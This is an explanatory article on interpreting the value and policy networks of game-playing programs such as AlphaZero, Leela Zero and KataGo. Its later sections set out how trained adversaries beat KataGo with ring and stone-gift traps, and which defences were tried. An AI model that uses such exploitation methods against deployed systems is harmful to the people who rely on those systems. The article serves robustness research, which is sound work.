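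Selectivity was high for most of the connecting patterns, particularly on boards where completing the pattern wins at once. The best layers were near the end of the network for those boards, and in the middle when the pattern was useful but not yet decisive. Lovering and colleagues see a similar tendency in the chess results, where check is most readable in late layers and material imbalance in early ones. They suggest, but did not test, that immediate wins may take more layers to compute or may matter more directly for the choice of move.

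The behavioural tests use 100 boards per pattern. In a bridge test, White fills one of the two empty cells, and Black wins only by filling the other. By the end of training, the program could use all seven connecting patterns to win. It did less well with the other two patterns, filling cells that could not affect the game in about a quarter of those tests.

The program's reward partly explains this failure, because it is the same for a quick win and a slow one. In one endgame position where every sensible move had a value above 0.98, the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. When a win is nearly certain, avoiding dead cells brings no extra reward, so training does little to make the network encode them. In an undecided game, however, a wasted move can lose the game, and the failure rate does not distinguish these positions from nearly certain wins. Lovering and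 colleagues describe the program as "either blind or agnostic" to some winning moves.

### Search first, network later

Across 21 checkpoints, Lovering and colleagues found that play in the behavioural tests started to improve before the probe results did. Search also passed the tests earlier in training than the policy head alone. They conclude that the search finds the concepts first and the network learns them later. This is plausible because training pushes the policy head towards the search's visit shares, which a network can match more easily if it encodes the concepts.

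The network might instead have encoded the bridge first because it helps to predict results, and the search would then have benefited. The exceptions in the data are the *ladder* patterns, which run along an edge. Probes detected these early but with low selectivity, perhaps because a pattern confined to the edge has few possible positions and is easy to spot even on a rearranged board.

"Discovers" is a strong word for what the search does in the bridge test. The correct reply completes Black's chain, so a single simulation that tries it reaches a finished game and receives the true result from the rules. The search can therefore pass without using a concept. Lovering and colleagues similarly note that a program could pass all their tests of connecting patterns by always interrupting a chain that is about to win. They consider this less likely to be the full explanation because success rates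 differed somewhat between patterns.

The result also means that good play is limited evidence about the value head. A program that passes a test with search may succeed because of the rules, the policy head or the value head. Failure is more informative if the position requires the concept, because it shows that the program as a whole cannot use the concept in that situation.

### Present in the network or used by it

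Even a perfect probe is no evidence that the value head uses a concept. A probe for "White has a knight on f5", the earlier example, can be perfectly accurate on the raw input, before the first layer. It would be just as accurate whether the value head added 0.1 for the knight, subtracted 0.1 or ignored it.

A probe might also succeed because the network encodes something that usually accompanies the concept. For example, if a layer records how many pieces stand near a king, a probe could use this to predict king safety, and it would do well on new positions from the same source because the two go together there too. Testing on new positions guards against a probe that has memorised its training data, but McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out this kind of correlation. They also say that no particular r² marks the point where a concept counts as present, and they find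 a sudden jump in accuracy between layers or checkpoints more convincing than any fixed threshold.

A low probe score for a complicated concept doesn't necessarily mean the network lacks it. Stockfish's threats score, for example, combines the threats in a position with a judgement of how serious each one is. A network could represent every threat but weigh them differently, and the probe would still score poorly. Probes for single threats, such as whether a player can capture the queen, did better than the probe for the combined score, which suggests that something like this happened. The results also depend on using Stockfish 8 as the standard, since another engine or a grandmaster would have scored the positions differently.

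Networks from different training runs can recommend different moves even when their probe results are similar. McGrath and colleagues compared the policy head's replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, in four training runs. Two runs gave a pawn move to a6 a probability of at least 86%, and the other two gave a knight move to f6 at least 89%. Chess theory regards the two replies as about equally good, so the difference may not affect game results, but it does make a list of encoded concepts a poor basis for predicting which move the program will prefer.

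To show that a network uses a concept, researchers need an *intervention*, which means changing the concept and seeing whether the output changes. Editing the position is the obvious way to do this, but an edit can change more than the concept. If a researcher takes the knight off f5 and the value head's output falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the knight evidently mattered. But the edit also removes the knight's attack on the squares around the black king, and losing that attack might account for the whole drop. McGrath and colleagues give an example in which a clean edit is impossible. When a queen shields its own king from an attacking piece, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, and the value may change because of the check rather than the queen's safety.

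The alternative is to leave the position alone and edit the activations. To lower a probe's output by an amount δ with the smallest possible change, a researcher would replace the activations z with

z′ = z − δ · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The probe's output for z′ is exactly δ lower than for z. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on z′ and compares the value head's two outputs. If erasing the knight in this way lowers the value from 0.30 to 0.20, the later layers use what the probe found.

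If the value stays at 0.30, the network may ignore the knight, or the later layers may get the same information from activations that the probe did not use. The second explanation is more likely with sparse probes, which leave out most of the layer. A change in the value can also mislead, because AlphaZero's activations always lie between 0 and 15, and the edit could produce negative numbers that no real position causes. McGrath and colleagues warn that a network pushed this far from its normal activity may produce incoherent results.

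Neither group ran such an experiment, although other researchers have since done causal work on Leela Chess Zero's network. Lovering and colleagues come closest with their behavioural tests, which show that the program can represent a pattern and play it correctly. They point out that they did not check whether the program is more likely to misplay a pattern, such as a bridge, on boards where the probe misses it.

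## What the network encodes beyond human concepts

Researchers can only probe for a concept that someone has already defined. McGrath and colleagues recognised that their list of concepts might leave out things AlphaZero's network uses, so they also split its activations into recurring patterns without using labels.

Human concepts may fit the deeper layers of a strong network less well. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-strength chess transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65% accuracy. Guessing would be right half the time for a concept present in half the positions. The deeper layers may represent something else, or the same concepts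 in a form that is harder to read.

### Extra directions in AlphaZero's games

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) first checked whether AlphaZero's network represents its own games differently from human games. They recorded one layer's activations as a list of numbers for each position, then calculated the *rank* of the lists from each source. The rank is the smallest number of lists from which all the others can be made by scaling and adding. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2 because the third list is the sum of the first two. Replacing the third with (0, 0, 1) raises the rank to 3.

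In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269 and those from human games had a rank of 7,857, a difference of about 5%. This is modest evidence that the network encodes concepts unfamiliar to humans. A single strange position can raise the rank by adding a direction, even if that direction doesn't affect the value or the choice of move.

### Concept vectors from rejected lines

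Schut and colleagues used the search to find specific concepts. For each decision, the search records the line it chose and other lines it examined and rejected. If the choice depended on a concept, positions in the chosen line should score higher on that concept than positions in a rejected line.

The researchers assume that a concept's score is a weighted sum of activations, v·z, as in a probe. They look for the *concept vector* v with the smallest total weight, Σ|vᵢ|, that satisfies

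v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t steps into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the rejected line. As in a sparse probe, most of the weights end up at zero. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes the method as convex optimisation, a type of problem in which a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

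Suppose a layer has only three activations, and the search chose a quiet rook move over a capture.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 5, 4) | (2, 3, 2) | (−1, 2, 2) |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints as written, so in this example we require the chosen line to lead by at least 1 at each step. Neither of the first two activations is enough alone, because the first is higher in the chosen line only at step 1 and the second only at step 2. Using both, v = (1, 1, 0) gives the chosen line 5 against 4 at step 1 and 6 against 5 at step 2, with a total weight of 2. The vector v = (0, 0, 0.5) also gives it a lead of 1 at both steps, with 1.5 against 0.5 and then 2 against 1, but has a total weight of 0.5. No vector that meets the requirement has a smaller total weight, so this is the concept vector,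 and a position's score is half its third activation.

The calculation can score any position on this concept, but it does not show what the third activation responds to. That might be an open file, a weak king or something chess players have no word for. The concept might also fit these two lines only by chance, because a layer with thousands of activations will almost always have some vector that fits a handful of constraints.

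The vector also describes the search's choices, which depend on both the policy and value heads and sometimes on the rules. A concept that separates chosen lines from rejected ones might affect the policy head but have little effect on the value head.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the vectors, first by *teachability*. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that scored highly on a concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves more often in other high-scoring positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

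The other filter tested for *novelty*. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. They kept the vector if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The human direction can produce only (3, 0), with a squared error of 16, while AlphaZero's can produce (0, 4), with a squared error of 9, so the vector passes. This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 initial vectors, 24 would pass the teachability filter and about 17 would pass both.

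A concept passes the novelty filter when human games represent it poorly, but some players may still know it. Failing the teachability filter is only weak evidence that a vector is meaningless, because the weaker program may have lacked the background to learn the concept from examples. The concepts that pass both filters are useful for teaching, but they are not a complete list of what the value head responds to.

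### Lessons for four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. Four top grandmasters solved puzzles based on them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in total. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
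|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the tests appear to have been small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and the group's correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52.

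The study also had no comparison group, since all four players studied AlphaZero's solutions. They may have learned the concepts, become used to AlphaZero's style in general, or found the later puzzles easier. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped separate these explanations.

After seeing AlphaZero's continuation of a puzzle, the grandmasters could discuss the plan behind a particular move in ordinary chess terms. But neither they nor the researchers defined the concept precisely enough for someone else to score a new position on it. The test measured whether the players found the moves, which strong players can often do without being able to state a rule.

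This limits what a person can verify about a value function whose criteria have no names. If the value head rewards extra material, anyone can count the pieces in a new position and predict the direction of the effect. To predict the effect of an unnamed concept, a person has to run the network or ask a trained grandmaster, who matched AlphaZero's move about half the time. Researchers can still experiment with the concept by finding positions that score highly on it or by editing it in the activations. But they have to judge from examples whether the network should reward it, and they may miss positions where it leads to bad play.

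### Checkerboards in Leela Zero's value head

Another approach is to trace the network's weights backwards from its output. Haoxing Du (2023) did this in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* for a 40-layer version of Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. Each layer outputs 256 *channels*, each a 19×19 grid with one number for each point on the board.

The value head turns these channels into a single number in a few steps:

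1. At each point, it takes a weighted sum of the 256 channels. This gives one 19×19 grid, which Du calls the value board.
2. It computes 256 value features from the numbers on the value board.
3. It adds up the value features with fixed weights and squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1.

Only 55 of the 256 value features matter in the last step. Six raise the value and 49 lower it, while the other 201 have weights below one ten-millionth. When Du traced the 55 features back to the value board, both groups formed checkerboard patterns, offset from each other by one column. The network therefore places evidence that the player to move is winning on different points of the grid from evidence that the player is losing.

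Leela Zero produces a checkerboard pattern that no Go player would have suggested looking for. Image networks often produce similar patterns, but the usual explanation involves operations that Leela Zero does not use, so the cause is still unknown.

Du's analysis shows how Leela Zero's value head calculates its output, but not what makes a position good. The head adds up numbers computed by the 40 layers before it, and those numbers come from many channels, none with a negligible weight. To find out what the network scores highly, researchers would still need to explain what those channels represent.

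Reading weights can nevertheless lead to predictions that nobody would otherwise think to test. In the policy head, Du found that the score for passing comes mainly from the top edge of the grid, with a smaller contribution from the third row from the bottom. This suggested that good moves on that row would make the network more likely to pass, even though such moves have nothing to do with passing. Du built an artificial position and rotated it to make four boards, which are equivalent under the rules of Go. The network's pass probability was two to three times as high on the board with the good moves on the third row from the bottom as on the others.

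### Reading a ladder

Du also studied how Leela Zero judges a *ladder*, a forced sequence in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it. The stones form a staircase across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. If the defender already has a stone in the path (a *ladder breaker*), the group can escape, so whether to start a ladder can depend on a single stone far away.

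Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. Leela Zero's policy head gave the attacker's ladder move a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The network had learned this distinction without a hand-written ladder feature.

Du used *activation patching* to find where the network stores this information. In this method, the researcher runs the network on the board without a breaker but replaces some of its activations with those from the board with a breaker. If the output changes as though a breaker were present, the replaced activations carry the information.

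Replacing channel 118 in the first five layers, which changes only 1,805 numbers, produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Based on the average figures, replacing channel 118 would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%, even though the board still has no breaker. The network also computes its assessment of the ladder about as early as it can, because information can travel only two points per layer in each direction.

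Channel 118 carries information about the ladder breaker, although it looks like a ladder detector. When Du moved one stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy head's output changed completely but channel 118 barely changed, so other parts of the network must recognise the ladder itself. Du could explain only part of how the channel forms. A set of 154 channels, counted separately in each of the first four layers, recovered about 40% of its effect.

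Du measured these effects on the policy head, for ladders running in one direction. The other three directions appear to have their own similar channels. The network was also less accurate on ladders that started out longer or shorter than those in the test boards. Du attributes the lower accuracy on longer ladders to the training games, where long ladders are very rare because players seldom play ladders out. An account of how the network processes typical ladders may therefore not apply to unusual ones.

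A network's concept may resemble a human one but differ in important ways. Go players count a group's *liberties*, the empty points next to it, to see how close it is to capture. An expert Go player commenting on Du's post expects Leela Zero to track something less precise, such as how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. A group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the attacker has to make a connection first. The number can also depend on each player's goals, and it need not be a whole number. If so, "the network counts liberties" would be a fair summary for most positions but could give wrong predictions in complicated fights.

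### Features without labels

Researchers now often look for a network's concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a combination of a few *features* in a long learned list. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) explains that training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, h is the list of feature strengths, and λ sets how strongly training favours using few features.

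Researchers can find features this way without naming concepts beforehand, but they still have to interpret them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied closely related methods to a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero. They replaced each of its modules with a version that computes approximately the same output, using about 30 active features per square out of 16,384. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of thing, from 1 to 5. Features from one method averaged 4.15 and those from the other 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons.

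Two features in the last layer track the value head's output. When the "high value" feature was active, the network rated the position above 0.8 in 89.9% of cases, but the feature was active in only 41.6% of the positions rated that high. When the "low value" feature was active, the network rated the position below −0.8 in 83.1% of cases, and the feature was active in 77.7% of the positions rated that low. These features help little with finding the value head's criteria, since they indicate how the network rates a position but not why.

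Lin and colleagues traced one of the network's mistakes partly to a feature that detects White's own pawns. In the position they studied, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the policy head gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen move. The feature was active on g2, where White has a pawn that plays no part in the mate. When the researchers switched the feature off on that square, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board instead raised it to 91.7%.

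The close match between these results matters because editing a board and editing activations have different side effects. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pawn made the network give too much weight to defence. A probe would have detected the pawn, but not its effect on the choice of move. In a full game, the search would soon have tried the queen move and found the mate.

The same work mentions a 2024 study in which Yoann Poupart used sparse autoencoders on Leela Chess Zero to find features that separate good continuations from poor ones. Poupart's method combines feature discovery with the kind of contrast that Schut and colleagues used.

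*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) decomposed two layers of Maia-3, a network trained to predict human moves, into 8,192 features. Many matched familiar tactics, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Some made no sense until the researchers looked at which squares activated them. Monroe and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. The findings also may not apply to self-play programs, because encoding human concepts probably helps a network imitate people.

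### How much of the value output the features explain

Neither group reports how much of the value head's output its features account for. Lin and colleagues studied the network's policy side, and Monroe and colleagues measured how accurately their features reconstructed the outputs of the two layers.

The features that Lin and colleagues found explain more than 60% of the variance in each module's output, and Monroe and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 1.6%. Neither figure measures how well the features preserve what the value head uses. Suppose a layer has two activations, with variances of 99 and 1, and the value head uses only the second. Features that perfectly reconstruct only the first would explain 99% of the layer's variance but none of the variation in the value head's output. Features can also miss much of the variance but preserve everything the value head uses.

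Researchers could test this directly by running the value head on the rebuilt activations and comparing the result with its original output over many positions. If the features accounted for 95% of the variation in value, they could ask how much of that came from features they could interpret. They would also need to check the positions where the two outputs differed most, since high average agreement could hide a few large errors.

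Even a complete list of features would not show how the network uses each one. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues studied this in *Playing Dumb* (2026) using Maia-2, which predicts a human player's move from the position and the player's rating. They selected more than a million positions in which the network predicts a serious mistake for weak players and the best move for strong ones. They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, changing only the rating while keeping the positions and the network's weights fixed.

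The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. The share of best moves among the network's predictions, however, rose from 14.4% in the lowest rating band to 89.4% in the highest. The network therefore encoded the same concepts whether it was predicting good moves or bad ones. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last step, which turns activations into moves, the share of best moves in the lowest band rose to 82.8%.

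Strengthening sparse autoencoder features that were relevant to each position raised the share in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features, and left the probes' accuracy practically unchanged. A similar experiment on AlphaZero's value head could measure a feature's influence on the value even if nobody could name the feature.

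## Value errors that search hides

Researchers could know which features move the value head's output and still not know whether the output is right. For most chess and Go positions nobody knows the true value, but in small games a computer can work it out exactly. Grupen and colleagues looked for errors in three such games: tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four.

### Perfect play with a faulty value head

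Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that the researchers could compare the value head's output with the true result in all of them. With search, their AlphaZero-style program soon learned to draw against a perfect opponent, the best possible result, but its value head was much less reliable.

Grupen and colleagues measured the squared difference between the value head's output and the true value, which can be at most 4. An error above 1 means that the value head rates the losing player as ahead, since the error for a drawn position can't exceed 1. The error was above 3 in about 4% of positions, which for a won position means an output below −0.73. In one position shown in the paper, the policy head gives the highest probability to the winning move while the value head predicts a loss.

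The errors were largest in positions that came up rarely or never in training. For comparison, the researchers trained another program whose self-play games started from random positions, so its training covered far more of the game. This second program made almost no errors above 3. The standard program's errors seem to come from gaps in its training data, not from the size of its network.

The program lost no games because of these errors, partly because a program that plays well seldom reaches the positions where they occur. Tic-tac-toe is also so short that the search usually reaches true results soon after a wrong estimate, and those results outweigh the estimate in the averages.

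Search corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. The selection formula gives more simulations to a move that the value head overrates, and one of those simulations may reach the refutation. An underrated move gets fewer simulations, so the wrong estimate may stand.

Search also made up for weaknesses in the policy head. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) replayed the tic-tac-toe matches with moves taken directly from the policy head, and the program did considerably worse.

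### Finding errors by playing badly

The two larger games have too many positions to check them all. Grupen and colleagues instead had the trained program play itself 100,000 times at each, always choosing the move with the lowest visit share. This reached positions that ordinary self-play tends to miss. They kept every distinct endgame position with a squared error above 1: 10,241 on the 4×4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four. Three separately trained networks all misjudged the 4×4 positions, so these errors were not specific to one training run.

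The average error was 2.63 on the 4×4 board and 2.36 in Connect Four. An error of 2.63 corresponds to an output of −0.62 for a won position. These averages cover only positions selected for large errors, so they don't show how accurate the value head is overall. The counts depend on how many endgames the 100,000 games passed through, so they aren't error rates.

The networks were also small, with four blocks of layers with a width of 128, and their searches in training used 25 or 50 simulations. AlphaZero used 20 layers and 800 simulations for chess. A larger network might do better on unfamiliar positions. In the dissertation, Grupen says that analyzing a game as large as Go equally thoroughly is an open problem.

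### Measuring disagreement between search and value

Grupen and colleagues also measured how far the value head agrees with the moves the search prefers. They first turn the value head's outputs into move probabilities:

π_v(a) = e^v(a) / Σ e^v(b)

Here v(a) is the value head's output for the position after move a, from the point of view of the player making the move, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. The *policy-value divergence* is the KL divergence between the search's visit shares π and these probabilities:

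D = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_v(a) )

D is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows when the search concentrates on moves that the value head rates poorly. Despite the name, the formula uses the search's visit shares, not the policy head's probabilities. On the positions found through bad play, D averaged 1.41 on the 4×4 board and 0.975 in Connect Four.

These figures are hard to interpret alone because D can be well above zero when nothing is wrong. Suppose there are ten legal moves and the search gives all its visits to one winning move.

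| True situation | Value head's outputs | D |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen move wins | Correct: +1 for the chosen move, −1 for the rest | 0.80 |
| All ten moves win | Correct: +1 for every move | 2.30 |
| Only the chosen move wins | Uninformative: 0 for every move | 2.30 |
| Only the chosen move wins | Reversed: −1 for the chosen move, +1 for the rest | 4.21 |

The value head's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the formula can make one move at most e² (about 7.4) times as probable as another. A search that concentrates on a single move will always differ from a distribution this flat. This may explain why the tic-tac-toe program trained from random positions had a higher divergence than the standard one, even though its values were far more accurate. The measure is more useful for comparing two networks on the same positions.

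The researchers made that comparison after changing the training in two ways. During self-play, the program sometimes chose its move from π_v instead of the visit shares. They also trained on a rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy of each position, choosing the copy whose estimated value differed most from the original's. Rotating a board doesn't change its true value, so if the two estimates differ, at least one is wrong.

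| | 4×4 tic-tac-toe, standard | 4×4 tic-tac-toe, changed training | Connect Four, standard | Connect Four, changed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 2.63 | 1.20 | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Policy-value divergence | 1.41 | 0.327 | 0.975 | 0.425 |

The comparison is biased towards the new method, because the list consists of positions where the standard program had failed. Even so, an average error above 1 means the improved value head still favoured the wrong player in some of them.

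### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, value errors can lose games even for a program that searches far more than it needs to beat any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent, or *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo. Its tree search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

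The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It left stones scattered across KataGo's area that human players would treat as dead. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which KataGo had trained on and was using in these games, the scattered stones denied KataGo points for the area around them. After its last move, KataGo's value head typically predicted a win with more than 99.5% probability, yet KataGo won only 3 of 250 such games.

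A little search hid this error. The adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but could not exploit it at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also blocked the attack with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a second adversary against the protected program.

The second adversary found a weakness that search did not remove. It builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a chain that closes into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does nothing to save the ring, although someone who has played Go for a few months might find the necessary move. When the adversary captures the ring, KataGo loses so many stones and so much territory that it cannot recover.

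| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The adversary's win rate at ten million visits is less precise, because it comes from 50 games and the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 58% to 84%. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

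The adversary beats KataGo only because of this error. It is otherwise a weak player that loses to amateurs, and it ranked among novices in more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on the public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues also cite a parallel study by Finbarr Timbers and others, who trained an opponent against a close replica of AlphaZero. This opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations.

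### A wrong value until the last moment

In games KataGo lost, its value output typically stayed above a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, then fell sharply, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. A 99% chance of winning is +0.98 on AlphaZero's scale, so the drop is close to the earlier example of a fall from +0.98 to −0.98.

The Go expert worked out when KataGo last had a chance to win, to rule out a last-minute blunder as the cause of the fall. On average, this was 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 lost games at 1,600 visits per move, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 lost games at ten million visits. After that point no reply could save the game, so a confident prediction of victory was almost as wrong as it could be.

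Averaging does not remove this kind of shared error. Suppose a search evaluates 100 positions a few moves ahead. In 97 of them, the doomed ring is still on the board and the value head outputs +0.98. In the other three, the adversary has captured it and the output is −0.98. The average is still 0.92. To correct it, the search has to send many more simulations down the line that ends in the capture, but the policy head may give those moves low priors. The policy head shares most of its layers with the value head, and KataGo lost every game to the adversary when it played from the policy head alone.

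The adversary's training also shows what kind of error search can catch. About two-fifths of the way through, the adversary was using a different method to beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, which KataGo could usually still save until the move before the capture. This attack won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary began to beat searching opponents consistently only after it learned to set traps that were decided several moves before the capture.

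### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues tested how KataGo's network responds to a ring by comparing pairs of almost identical positions. They recoloured or moved one or two stones to turn a complete ring into a broken one, which had little or no effect on the score and did not change the best next moves. In two of the pairs, the group was lost whether or not it formed a ring, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

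The network's activity differed most clearly at layer 26, where two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a comparison of the original network with a later version trained on ring positions, but not in a control pair of boards that both had a broken ring.

These channels respond to the ring, but they may not be where the mistake begins, since the later version already differed markedly from the original at around layer 21. Applying Du's activation patching to these channels would test more directly whether they cause the wrong value.

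KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested that the error may come from counting the same liberties more than once. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information about its liberties from different parts of the group. In a ring-shaped group, this information could travel around the ring, and the network would count the same liberties again each time. If a ring had three liberties and the information went round twice, the group would look as safe as one with six. This fits the network's overconfidence, but the activation comparisons do not show such double counting.

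### How much more search helps

More search reduced KataGo's losses. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions from lost games, each position being KataGo's last chance to win that game. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight with 500,000.

A higher win rate alone could have other explanations. KataGo might build fewer rings when it searches more, or the adversary might do worse because its model of KataGo assumes no search. In the ten positions, the ring already existed and the adversary had no further influence, so the improvement must come from KataGo's own search.

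The adversary's later training made the traps harder to find. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move. When they gave KataGo a billion visits in each position, it still chose a losing move in all five. Branwen's argument about unlimited search also applies to KataGo, but even a billion visits were far from that limit in these positions.

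### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions that Wu had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary was winning only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games against KataGo with search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

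In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. Each time, they froze the defended program and trained new adversaries against it.

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year and no longer lost to the original adversary. Training the adversary further raised its win rate from 0% back to 92% and used only 8% as much computing power as the defence. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently for no benefit, and then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives.

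For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, compared with a few tenths of a percent for the ring positions in its official training. The final version of KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but not the last one, which was trained against it.

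For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, in which each layer mostly combines numbers from neighbouring points. They trained a Go program from scratch with a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into small patches and, in each layer, can combine information from any of them. They estimate that the program reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move and exceeds it at 65,536.

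The table shows how often the new adversaries won. A dash means Tseng and colleagues report no win rate for that amount of search.

| Defended program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the contest | – | 59% | 42% |
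| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The original program had lost 72% of its games even at ten million visits, while most of the defended versions lost less than that at 65,536. The separately trained adversary won often at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096, so more search hid most of the weakness that the adversary had found. The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games, where the undefended version beat the final one 66% of the time.

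Defending against known attacks took relatively little computing power. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from two of the new adversaries to its training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary with the larger ring, which won 75% of its games. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

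The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024. That same month, the KataGo project began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. A later network might have overcome the weakness, but good results against older adversaries would not be enough to show that. Someone would have to train a new adversary against it.

### Why the errors survive training

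The vision transformer has the same weakness, although it can combine information from the entire board in every layer. This rules out one simple explanation, Wu's proposal that convolutional networks might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. The original adversary had never trained against a transformer, but it won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits.

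A lack of depth is also an unlikely cause. If the transformer's 16 layers gave it too few steps to analyse a ring on a full-sized board, it should do better on small boards, but Tseng and colleagues constructed a ring position on an 11×11 board that it still misjudged. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. Becoming a stronger player did not help either, since the transformer grew more vulnerable to the original adversary as its training progressed.

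Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays itself has an opponent with the same blind spots. Training could teach the value head this error if both players treat a ring as safe. The opponent doesn't attack it, the ring survives, and its owner often wins. Training then labels the positions from those wins +1, so a high value correctly predicts the results of the program's own games and becomes wrong only when an opponent plays differently.

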